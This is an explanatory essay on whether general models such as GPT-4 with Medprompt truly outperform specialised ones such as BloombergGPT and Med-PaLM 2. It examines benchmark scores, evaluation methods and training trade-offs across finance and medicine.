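# BloombergGPT, Med-PaLM and Medprompt: what it shows when general AI models overtake specialised ones

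## What it means to specialise a language model, and how to test whether it helps

BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 are specialised language models from 2023. Bloomberg trained the first for finance, and Google trained the second for medicine. GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI with no announced training for either field, outperformed both. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan et al., 2023) found GPT-4 ahead of BloombergGPT on most of the financial tests for which both had scores. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee et al., 2023) used a prompting method called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's scores above Med-PaLM 2's on medical exam questions. People often cite these results as proof that specialising a language model is not worthwhile.

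In a LinkedIn post that was online by May 2024, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that BloombergGPT's defeat fitted a pattern in which "the smartest generalist frontier models beat specialized models in specialized topics". (A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time.) He added that firms' proprietary data might be less useful than they thought. HFS Research's executive briefing, *GenAI could destroy the value of proprietary data*, quoted the post and further argued that such data loses value as general models improve.

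### Training, prompting and F1

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its predictions depend on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. If someone later trains the finished model further to make a new version, the original is called the base model. Fine-tuning is one kind of further training, which uses examples of the answers the developer wants, such as exam questions with good replies.

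A user can also steer a model without changing its parameters. Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt, the text that the user gives the model. For example, a prompt might contain five headlines with their correct labels, followed by a sixth for the model to label. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. A model's score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Nori and colleagues cite a case in which changing only the prompt moved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than 10%.

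Many financial and biomedical tests ask a model to label things, for example to find every chemical and disease that a scientific abstract connects. Plain accuracy suits such tasks badly, because a model that labels almost nothing makes few mistakes. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right labels that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

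F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, even if the other is high. *BioGPT* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports one system with a precision of 23.0 and a recall of 4.9 on a chemical–disease test. Its F1 is about 8, whereas a plain average would be about 14. When a task has several labels, researchers compute F1 for each label and average the results, sometimes giving common labels more weight and sometimes weighting all labels equally, so F1 figures from different tasks are not interchangeable.

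### Three ways to specialise

A developer can specialise a model from the start by pretraining it on a mix rich in the field's text. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) trained PubMedBERT entirely on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, while about half of BloombergGPT's training text was financial. Starting from scratch also lets the developer choose the vocabulary of tokens. BERT, a general model that Google released in 2018, breaks the drug name "naloxone" into four tokens and "acetyltransferase" into seven, whereas PubMedBERT has a single token for each. The drawback is that the developer must pay for all of the pretraining, including the part in which the model learns ordinary English.

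Training an existing base model further costs less than training a new one from scratch. The developer can continue pretraining on text from the field, as with BioBERT, which is BERT trained further on PubMed text, or fine-tune on the field's questions and answers, as Google did for Med-PaLM 2. The new model inherits the base model's general ability and usually its vocabulary, though it may lose some of that ability in training. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) notes that such training can improve a model's performance inside the field and worsen it outside.

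The remaining way is to supply the field's material when the model is used. The user, or software working for the user, puts solved examples or relevant documents in the prompt. This specialises the system around the model without changing the model itself. Medprompt works partly like this, picking solved medical questions that resemble the one being asked. A bank that feeds its own reports to GPT-4 in this way still benefits from its private data. HFS Research's inference from Mollick's pattern to the collapse of proprietary data therefore needs more support than a table of model scores.

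### What researchers believed before GPT-4

Until early 2023 most of the evidence in biomedicine favoured specialised models, and some of it came from well-controlled tests. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned several models in the same way on thirteen biomedical datasets and averaged the results into one score. BERT, a general model, scored 76.11. RoBERTa, a general model trained on about ten times as much text, scored 76.46, only 0.35 points higher. PubMedBERT, trained on a modest amount of text from biomedical abstracts, scored 81.16, about five points above BERT.

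Gu and colleagues also concluded that pretraining from scratch beats continued pretraining, because PubMedBERT scored higher than BioBERT's 80.34. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that PubMedBERT beats the general models. When they trained PubMedBERT by hiding word fragments for the model to guess, instead of whole words, its score fell to 79.62, which was below BioBERT's but still above the general models'.

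BioGPT extended the case for specialisation to models that write text. Luo and colleagues trained it from scratch on 15 million PubMed abstracts and compared it with GPT-2 medium, a general model with the same architecture and nearly the same size (355 million parameters against BioGPT's 347 million). They fine-tuned both on each task.

| Task | GPT-2 medium (F1) | BioGPT (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical–disease relations | 37.39 | 44.98 |
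| Drug–target interactions | 28.45 | 38.42 |
| Drug–drug interactions | 24.68 | 40.76 |
| Sorting abstracts by hallmark of cancer | 81.84 | 85.12 |

Greater size alone did not seem to make general models good at specialised tasks either. Luo and colleagues pointed to earlier work in which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did poorly on biomedical tasks. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared twelve models, from 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks that used patients' electronic records. Small clinical models clearly beat every prompting approach, even when they were fine-tuned on little labelled data. These small models had both clinical text in pretraining and labelled examples of the task, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of clinical pretraining. But the study also found that clinical pretraining let smaller models match or beat much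 larger general ones.

Citing BioGPT and the clinical study among others, *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) argued that results from specialised models show that general models "cannot replace them", and gave this as a reason for building a new one. The inference was reasonable for the general models tested in the cited studies. Those did not include GPT-4, which became public in March 2023, the same month as the BloombergGPT paper. Later that year, in the Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues agreed that field-specific pretraining had given early models an "unambiguous advantage", but they attributed it to that generation's small size and limited computing power and asked whether it still held. The Microsoft researcher Hoifung Poon co-authored the PubMedBERT, BioGPT and Medprompt papers, so the doubt came partly from someone who had helped to establish the belief in field-specific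 pretraining.

### Three questions behind one score table

A table of scores for a specialised model and a general model can seem to answer three questions: which available system is best, whether specialising a given base model improves it, and whether field-specific data or greater scale improves performance more for a fixed budget.

A specialised model can score below a general one even when specialising improved it. In an invented example, base model A scores 70 on a test, then 75 after its developer trains it further on text from the field. Model B, an unrelated general model from another company, scores 80. B is the better choice on score alone, but specialising still added five points to A. If a table leaves out A's original score, readers see only that the specialised version lost to B, and may well conclude that the extra training was useless. The opposite mistake is also possible.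 If A had scored 85 and its specialised version 82, the specialised version would have beaten B and looked like a success, even though the training had lowered A's score by three points.

Comparing 75 with 80 is a cross-model comparison, which tests a specialised model against a different developer's general model. Buyers need this comparison, along with facts that accuracy tables don't contain. One reader replied to Mollick's post that companies also weigh cost, control, security and privacy. The comparison is weak evidence of why one model scored higher, because the two models differ in size, training text, fine-tuning and often the testers' prompts, and any of these could account for the gap. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have beaten BloombergGPT because it was larger, but their comparison could not confirm or refute that.

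Setting 70 against 75 is a same-base comparison, a test of a specialised model against the base model it came from. This is the way to find out whether specialising helped, but *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds two conditions. Testers should tune the prompt separately for each model, because a prompt that suits one may handicap the other, and they should allow for statistical error. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about two points, so a lead of one or two points may be luck. The extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), reviewed earlier medical models and recorded whether their developers had met each condition, starting with whether they had compared the model with its base at all.

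Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch, so there is no base model to compare it with. The closest substitute would be a general model with the same size and training compute, which GPT-4 is not. GPT-2 medium was nearly such a model for BioGPT.

The budget question needs another test. Suppose, in the invented example, that the money that took A from 70 to 75 could have paid for enough extra general training to reach 77. Specialising would then have helped, but it would have been the worse purchase. The answer also depends on which costs are counted. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) separates the costs of general pretraining, specialisation and running the finished model. A developer can spread the cost of general pretraining over many fields, but pays for specialisation in each field and for running the model at every use. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via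 Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024) argues for small specialised models because one can outperform a larger general model in its own field and cost less to run.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and varied the text. They started from Qwen2.5, a family of general models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on a single pass through 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages, and others on seven passes through a legal, medical or accounting extract of 8.4 billion tokens. They then tested the models on Brazilian professional exams and measured perplexity, here the inverse of the probability that a model gives to the right answer (1 is certainty, and 4 is an even guess among four options). The specialised versions did better in their own fields at every size. The researchers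 had expected the benefit of specialising to shrink in larger models, which have room to learn everything, but the 14-billion-parameter legal version reached its best result with 4.3 times less computation than its general counterpart. The general versions did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so the specialised extracts were not simply better-written pages.

This is decent evidence that field text can be the better choice for a developer who already has a base model, though it comes from one web corpus, four model sizes and multiple-choice exams. Because each pair of models had the same number of parameters, the experiment did not compare a specialised model with a larger general one, which is the comparison most people have in mind when they cite GPT-4.

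The researchers also didn't have to do Qwen2.5's original pretraining themselves. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) includes pretraining in the total. It considers a developer who wants a model for each of K fields, trains one shared model from scratch on D tokens of mixed text, then makes K copies and trains each on D′ tokens from its own field. The total is D + K × D′ tokens. A token of shared training benefits all K models and a token of field text only one, so splitting becomes worthwhile when one more token of field text reduces a model's prediction error, on average, more than K times as much as one more token of mixed text would, or more than sixteen times as much for the paper's sixteen fields.

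A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates the trade-off. The researchers had a tiny model memorise two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When they overlapped by half or not at all, and training time was short, recall peaked with 20% to 40% of the budget on shared training, because the two books together held more than one small model could store. With real web text, the best split for a larger budget had more shared tokens in total, but they made up a smaller fraction of the budget. Larger models needed more shared training before splitting helped at all. That need not conflict with the Brazilian exam results, since Qwen2.5 had been through a long general pretraining before anyone specialised it. The largest model that Seto and colleagues used to test their formula had 2.7 billion parameters, about a twentieth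 of BloombergGPT's 50 billion.

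## BloombergGPT and GPT-4 on financial tasks

Bloomberg sells financial data, news and analysis through the Bloomberg Terminal, software that traders and analysts subscribe to. To train BloombergGPT, the company's researchers assembled FinPile, a collection of English financial documents dated from March 2007 to July 2022 and containing 363 billion tokens. They added 345 billion tokens from three public collections: The Pile (which includes computer code and academic papers), C4 (filtered web pages) and Wikipedia. Financial text made up 51% of the total.

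Most of FinPile came from public sources, although Bloomberg owned the dataset. About 82% was web pages that Bloomberg had collected from sites with financially relevant information, and another 4% was company filings. Bloomberg's own news and analysis came to 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the whole training corpus. BloombergGPT is therefore a poor test of Mollick's suggestion that firms' proprietary data is less useful than they think.

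### A design limited by financial text

Wu and colleagues had a budget of 1.3 million hours on A100s, Nvidia chips for training AI models. To choose the model's size, they used the Chinchilla scaling laws, formulas from 2022 for calculating how large a model to train, and on how much text, with a fixed amount of computation. For this budget, the formulas gave 50 to 53 billion parameters and 1.1 to 1.2 trillion tokens of training text, but the corpus had only about 700 billion tokens.

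The researchers had no more financial text to add and wanted FinPile to make up at least half of the total, which limited how much general text they could use. They chose the largest model they could train on the full corpus while keeping about 30% of their computation in reserve for failures and restarts.

BloombergGPT had 50.6 billion parameters. Training ran on 512 A100s for about 53 days and took 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The researchers stopped after 569 billion tokens, about 80% of one pass through the corpus, because the model's predictions on held-out text were no longer improving. They had already reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, three times. They thought much longer training might still have helped.

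Bloomberg gave the model a large vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and made every digit a separate token, hoping this would help it handle numbers. But Bloomberg derived the vocabulary from The Pile, not FinPile, so BloombergGPT lacked the kind of specialist vocabulary that PubMedBERT had.

### Bloomberg's own tests

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models that they could run themselves: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B. They gave all four models the same prompts, without instructions or a chain of thought. Their paper does not cover GPT-4, which had only just been released.

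The public tests covered five tasks. In Financial PhraseBank, the model judges whether a sentence from the news is positive, negative or neutral for an investor. In FiQA, it does the same for a particular target in a headline or social media post. The third task is to answer yes-or-no questions about headlines on gold, such as whether the headline mentions a rising price. In ConvFinQA, the model answers a series of linked questions about a company's earnings report, and most of the questions need arithmetic on figures from a table. The last task is entity recognition, in which the model finds the people, organisations and places named in financial agreements.

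BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on these five tasks, compared with 54.4 for BLOOM, 53.0 for OPT and 51.9 for GPT-NeoX. It came first on every task except entity recognition, where GPT-NeoX, the smallest of the four models, beat it by 0.2 points.

Its lead was much larger on five internal sentiment tasks, for which Bloomberg had its own labelled data. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 again, while OPT, the next best, averaged 35.8. On company news, BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and OPT 21.0. These gaps are hard to interpret because the general models did worse than chance on company news, where guessing evenly among three labels would score about 33 or more. They may have given most stories the same wrong label because the five examples in the prompt did not make Bloomberg's labelling rule clear. Under that rule, "positive" means likely to raise long-term confidence in the company, so a headline about 10,000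 job cuts can be positive. Some of BloombergGPT's lead may therefore come from picking up the rule better, rather than from knowing more about finance. On social media posts, where the general models did not do so badly, BloombergGPT led OPT by only one point.

Two further internal tests separate financial knowledge from general skill more clearly. When the models only had to find names in a document, BLOOM did best, with an average F1 of 64.8 to BloombergGPT's 62.6. When they had to give the stock-market ticker of each company mentioned, such as "INTC" for Intel, BloombergGPT scored 64.8 and BLOOM 45.4. Training on financial text evidently helped with the second task, which requires knowing each company's ticker, but did little for the first. BloombergGPT's lead on the second task again did not extend to social media, where people often write the ticker itself and OPT scored highest.

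Overall, the paper's results favour specialisation. BLOOM had 3.5 times as many parameters as BloombergGPT and used 2.24 times the training compute, yet scored eight points lower on the public tasks. The comparison is imperfect because BLOOM is multilingual and only a third of its training text was English. OPT is closer to BloombergGPT in size and structure and scored 9.5 points lower, but its training used only 0.69 times as much compute. Neither comparison is as well controlled as the one between BioGPT and GPT-2 medium.

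### GPT-4's scores

Li and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, tested the July 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same five public tasks and on three others. They copied BloombergGPT's and BLOOM's scores from the Bloomberg paper. They also reported results for small models trained separately for each task.

| Task | BLOOM-176B | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
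|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank (F1) | 50.3 | 51.1 | 86 | 84 |
| FiQA (F1) | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Gold headlines (F1) | 76.5 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| ConvFinQA (accuracy) | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Entity recognition (F1) | 55.6 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Average | 54.4 | 62.5 | 78.7 | 82.1 |

GPT-4's prompt included twenty solved examples for entity recognition and five for each of the other tasks except ConvFinQA, which had none. The averages mix different measures, so they are only a rough guide.

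GPT-4's average score is 16 points higher than BloombergGPT's, and about five sixths of that difference comes from Financial PhraseBank and ConvFinQA. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 led by about four points on average, although it scored lower than BloombergGPT on entity recognition.

The PhraseBank gap probably has little to do with financial knowledge. All four models in Bloomberg's paper scored between 45 and 51, whereas ChatGPT scored 78 without any examples. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 with human feedback after pretraining. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely, which makes the model much better at following instructions. Wu and colleagues describe only plain pretraining for BloombergGPT, so it had to work out from five examples what counted as good news for an investor. Testing a version of BloombergGPT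 trained to follow instructions would show how much of the gap this explains.

The gap on ConvFinQA looks more like a real difference in ability. Bloomberg's testers gave BloombergGPT the correct answers to the earlier questions in each conversation. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own earlier answers, so one mistake could carry into the next calculation, yet GPT-4 still led by 33 points. Bloomberg counted only exact matches as correct, which may have lowered its model's score. The task mostly tests whether a model can find the right numbers and calculate with them. ChatGPT, which scored 59.9, made simple mistakes, in one case adding $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million to get $3,672 million, which is $1 billion too much.

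The smaller gaps are less reliable because the two teams did not use identical tests. For Financial PhraseBank and FiQA, each team set aside its own 20% of the data for testing. For the gold headlines, Bloomberg averaged over nine questions and Li and colleagues over six, because the dataset's creators had since filtered it. GPT-4 leads by only 3.8 points on the headlines, a gap that different questions could easily produce. Its four-point loss on entity recognition was measured on only 98 samples.

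### Why GPT-4 won

Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT because it is larger. This is hard to check, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, its training text or how much computation it took. GPT-4 very probably took far more computation than BloombergGPT, since even GPT-3, from 2020, took 1.82 times as much. But size and computation can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM was also larger than BloombergGPT and used more computation, yet it performed worse than BloombergGPT. The choice of training text and the training with human feedback probably mattered as well.

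GPT-4's training text is secret. It may have included some of the test questions and their answers, since the five public datasets came out between 2014 and 2022. It may also have included a great deal of finance. In that case both models had trained on financial text, in unknown amounts, and the comparison did not test a model with such text against a model without it.

Li and colleagues did not run GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tasks, where BloombergGPT had its largest leads over other models. Their result gave a buyer in 2023 good reason to prefer GPT-4 for public tasks like these, especially those involving calculation. It does not show that training BloombergGPT on financial text was a waste, and the comparisons with OPT and BLOOM in Bloomberg's own paper are still better evidence on that question.

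### Small models that beat GPT-4

The five small models in the last column of the table averaged 82.1, higher than GPT-4. Each had the advantage of training on labelled examples of its own task, and a company would need to build and maintain all five. But they are also specialised models, and far cheaper to run than GPT-4, so their scores complicate the usual story that general models overtake specialised ones.

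Their largest lead over GPT-4 was in entity recognition, and it came from a conditional random field, an older statistical method for labelling words in sequence, rather than a large language model. It was trained on part of a set of eight annotated financial agreements, about 55,000 words in total, and scored 82.7 on the rest, 26 points above GPT-4. When it was trained on a general dataset instead, it scored 17.2. The 65-point difference comes entirely from the training examples, although the training and test documents were similar enough to make the task easier than it would be on unfamiliar contracts.

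The three additional tasks follow the same pattern. On relation extraction, which involves identifying which of 22 possible relations connects two entities in a company filing, a small fine-tuned model called LUKE scored 56.3 and GPT-4 scored 46.9. On the sentiment of tweets about shares, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned model both scored about 72. On FinQA, a set of standalone calculation questions from earnings reports, GPT-4 and the fine-tuned FinQANet both scored about 69, but GPT-4's accuracy rose to 78.0 when the researchers asked it for a chain of thought. Financial professionals scored 91.2. Li and colleagues recommended general models for simpler tasks and fine-tuned ones for tasks such as extracting entities and relations. They also noted that using one general model takes less effort than using a separate model for every task.

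### What Bloomberg did next

In A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap* (April 2026), Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, Wayne Barlow, calls BloombergGPT "a research model" that is "not used at all in any of our products".

Bloomberg's current AI product is ASKB, an assistant that answers questions inside the Terminal. It entered beta testing in February 2026, and Bloomberg's *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026), a Dutch-language press release from 15 October, announced its general availability. ASKB is a set of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out several steps of a task by itself. They search Bloomberg's data, news and research, and combine the results into an answer with links to the sources. Bloomberg built ASKB on several commercial and open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), according to its launch announcement, reproduced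 in Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026). Barlow adds that it uses small custom models that Bloomberg builds itself. Different parts of the system use different models, sometimes for accuracy on a particular task and sometimes because a smaller model is faster.

This supports half of what Mollick wrote. The company that built the best-known financial language model now relies partly on other companies' models. But when a user asks a question, ASKB still gives those models Bloomberg's own material, including hundreds of millions of company documents and research from more than 800 providers. Bloomberg can also use this material to check the output, for example by testing whether a number in a summary appears in the source the summary cites. This check wouldn't work with a model that had only been trained on the documents, because it would have no source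 to cite.

ASKB is evidence of what Bloomberg considers worth building, but it doesn't show how well the system works. Bloomberg told A-Team Insight that it has internal accuracy targets, but it publishes neither the targets nor the results.

### Bridgewater's private judgements

In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers a service for fine-tuning models, published a study in which a specialised model beat frontier models on financial work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from investors' daily reading:

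- deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates will go
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- telling routine research documents from those with new analysis, and finding where that analysis ends
- finding where the standard text begins in a document
- finding where it begins in an email

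When the prompt only stated the task, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For news articles, they replaced a choice between relevant and irrelevant with three options, including "relevant but uninteresting". Average accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and software that optimises prompts automatically brought no further gain. The best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as OpenAI's GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%.

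The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its average score was 44.8% before fine-tuning and 84.7% after, with 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and a 13.8 times lower cost per task. The study could therefore compare the same model before and after specialised training, which was not possible with BloombergGPT. However, the write-up does not state which prompt the untuned Qwen received. Prompts alone had raised the frontier models' scores by about 25 points, so some of Qwen's 40-point gain may come from better instructions.

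The fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried answers and training made those that agreed with the labels more likely. Good labels alone were not enough, since a standard version of this method brought Qwen to 73.5%, still below the best frontier model. Qwen overtook that model after the researchers alternated between the tasks instead of mixing them in each batch, used a different formula for updating Qwen, and kept it from drifting too far from its best earlier version.

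The labels were also hard to get. The researchers first bought some from outside contractors, but models trained on them did poorly, and many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check everything would have been expensive, so they trained a model on the flawed labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the documents where the model's labels differed from the contractors'.

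Bridgewater's edition of the study, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text". The study did not test this directly, since nobody trained a version of Qwen on additional financial text for comparison, but the distinction makes sense. Pretraining on financial news teaches a model what such news usually contains, but not which stories Bridgewater's investors would stop to read. A small company's stock market debut is financial news, but it is of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies, and another fund might label the same article differently. Some of these preferences can be written into a prompt, which is why the instructions helped so much. The rest is judgement that investors can exercise but struggle to explain, and labelled examples can convey it.

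The result has limited scope because the test measured agreement with Bridgewater's investors, so a model trained on their decisions had information that the frontier models lacked. The write-up reports no test in which a frontier model's prompt included similar documents with the investors' labels, as Medprompt's prompts do with medical questions and answers. Such a test would show whether a model needs to be trained on the private labels.

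Fine-tuning can also give a model the lead without private labels. In a later experiment, Bridgewater (2026) fine-tuned another open-weight model, Kimi-K2.6, to turn questions into database queries, a task whose right answers do not depend on any investor's preferences. Trained on examples with verified answers, the model scored 88.55% on an expert-checked test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Bridgewater concluded that errors in the standard training data had been limiting the results of this kind of fine-tuning.

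## Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 with Medprompt on medical questions

Google built its medical models from existing general ones, so some of them can be compared with the general model they came from, which was not possible with BloombergGPT. The main test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its test portion has 1,273 questions, each with four possible answers in the version used here, so guessing would score about 25%.

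### Med-PaLM

Google fine-tuned PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, on tasks from many fields so that it would follow instructions, and called the result Flan-PaLM. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) turned Flan-PaLM into Med-PaLM with very little further training. They left its parameters unchanged and trained a "soft prompt", a block of 100 artificial tokens placed before the ordinary prompt. Each token is a list of 18,432 adjustable numbers, so the soft prompt added 1.84 million parameters, or about one for every 290,000 in Flan-PaLM. They trained it on 40 health questions of the kind the public asks, with answers by clinicians.

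Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, and the usual figure for Med-PaLM is 67.2%. The difference is about five questions, which could easily be chance. The 67.2% comes from a preliminary experiment in the paper's appendix, in which the researchers trained another soft prompt on multiple-choice questions, and not from the model that clinicians later rated. The general Flan-PaLM had already passed the exam's 60% mark, although Google Research calls Med-PaLM the first AI system to do so.

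Prompting affected the exam score more than this tuning did. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% with five solved examples in the prompt, and adding a chain of thought to the examples did not change the score. It reached 67.6% when it reasoned through each question 11 times and the researchers took the most common answer.

Med-PaLM's main improvement was in long answers. Both models and a group of clinicians answered 140 health questions, and a second group of clinicians rated the answers without knowing the source of each.

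| Share of answers that... | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with the scientific consensus | 62% | 93% | 93% |
| could lead to harm | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| leave out important information | 47% | 15% | 11% |
| contain incorrect or inappropriate content | 16% | 19% | 1% |

The rise in incorrect content is within the margin of error, but Med-PaLM clearly did not improve on this measure. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM wrote more detailed answers, which omitted less but left more room for mistakes. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the percentages are rough.

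Both models in this comparison have the same base, and specialising helped a great deal with one task and not at all with another. The forty examples probably taught Flan-PaLM what a good reply to a patient contains. They were too few to teach it much medicine, and it probably already had most of the knowledge it needed to write such replies.

### Med-PaLM 2

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes the changes from Med-PaLM. The researchers used a newer base model, PaLM 2, and fine-tuned the model itself instead of adding a soft prompt. They trained it on 193,000 multiple-choice questions from US and Indian exams and 64 examples of long answers, repeating the 64 examples often enough to make up a quarter of the training mix.

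The third change was a prompting method called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 reasoned answers to a question. It then receives the question with all 11 answers and writes an improved one. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Each question therefore takes 44 calls to the model.

Med-PaLM 2's best MedQA score was 86.5%, 19.3 points above the figure for Med-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues credit the new base, the medical fine-tuning and the prompting together, but they do not say how much each contributed. Their other scores allow a partial breakdown:

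- With the older prompting method, a vote among 11 answers, Med-PaLM 2 scored 83.7%. The new base and the fine-tuning together therefore account for about 16.5 points.
- Ensemble refinement raised the score to 85.4%, adding 1.7 points.
- The last 1.1 points came from a separate version of the model, fine-tuned only on MedQA's own training questions.

The paper does not give a score for PaLM 2 before its medical fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 16.5-point gain came from that fine-tuning. Most of it could have come from PaLM 2 being a better general model. Because of the last step, the version that scored 86.5% is also not the one whose long answers physicians rated.

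### How Medprompt works

Medprompt has a preparation stage, which runs once over a set of training questions with known answers, and a second stage that runs for every test question.

One training question is about a 22-year-old marathon runner with pain in his right ribs. Ribs 4 and 5 are stuck in the position they take when he breathes out, and the task is to pick which of four muscles would help correct this. Software turns the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GPT-4 then writes a chain of thought and chooses an answer. Here it chose the pectoralis minor, a chest muscle attached to the third, fourth and fifth ribs. That matches the official answer, so Medprompt stores the question with its embedding, the reasoning and the answer. If GPT-4 had chosen wrongly, Medprompt would have discarded the question.

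This filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that faulty reasoning can get through, and their own example seems to contain some. GPT-4 wrote that the muscle can pull the ribs down as the runner breathes out. The muscle actually lifts the ribs when the shoulder blade is held still, which is why it helps with ribs that are stuck down.

Now suppose that a test question describes a swimmer whose third rib does not rise when she breathes in (an invented example). Medprompt computes the embedding of this question, u, and compares it with each stored embedding, v, by cosine similarity:

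similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ. Medprompt picks the five stored questions with the highest similarity, probably including the one about the runner, and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's earlier reasoning, followed by the swimmer question.

GPT-4 answers the question five times. Medprompt shuffles the choices each time, because GPT-4 slightly favours some positions in a list regardless of what they contain. The most frequent answer is final, so if GPT-4 picks the pectoralis minor four times and another muscle once, the final answer is the pectoralis minor.

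### Which parts raised the score

GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt. Its error rate was 9.8%, which is 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's 13.5%. The difference is about 47 of the 1,273 questions, more than chance would readily explain. A larger version of Medprompt, with 20 examples in the prompt and 11 votes, reached 90.6%.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* shows how the score rose as the researchers added each part:

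| Prompt | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 81.7% |
| Five solved examples added, chosen at random | 83.9% |
| Chains of thought by GPT-4 added | 87.3% |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% |
| Vote among five answers with shuffled choices | 90.2% |

Nori and colleagues warn that the contribution of each part of Medprompt depends on the order in which they added the parts. Even so, the step most like specialisation, finding the medical questions closest to the one at hand, added only 1.1 points, while reasoning and voting, which work the same way in any subject, added 5.2.

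The researchers also compared GPT-4's chains of thought with the ones experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. They gave GPT-4 five fixed examples and took a single answer to each question. It scored 83.8% with the experts' reasoning and 86.9% with its own. GPT-4 wrote longer explanations and reasoned in smaller steps. Its explanations may also have suited GPT-4 better, so the result does not mean that GPT-4 explains medicine better than experts.

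A team that tries many prompts on the same questions may end up with one that suits only those questions. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not look at it until they had finished designing the prompt. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others, so the prompt was not fitted to the questions they had seen.

The researchers then tried Medprompt on exams in electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and on two sets of nursing questions. It raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over a prompt with no examples, compared with 7.1 on the medical datasets. Medprompt is therefore a general method for multiple-choice exams, not just medical ones.

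### What the comparison with Med-PaLM 2 tested

The Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 results both relied on elaborate prompts, and which model ranks higher depends on which scores one compares. This complicates the usual account that a general model with good prompts beat a specialised one.

| Model and prompt | Calls per question | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, five examples | 1 | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 (first release), five examples | 1 | 81.4% |
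| GPT-4-base, five examples | 1 | 86.1% |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 44 | 85.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2, best version | up to 44 | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 5 | 90.2% |

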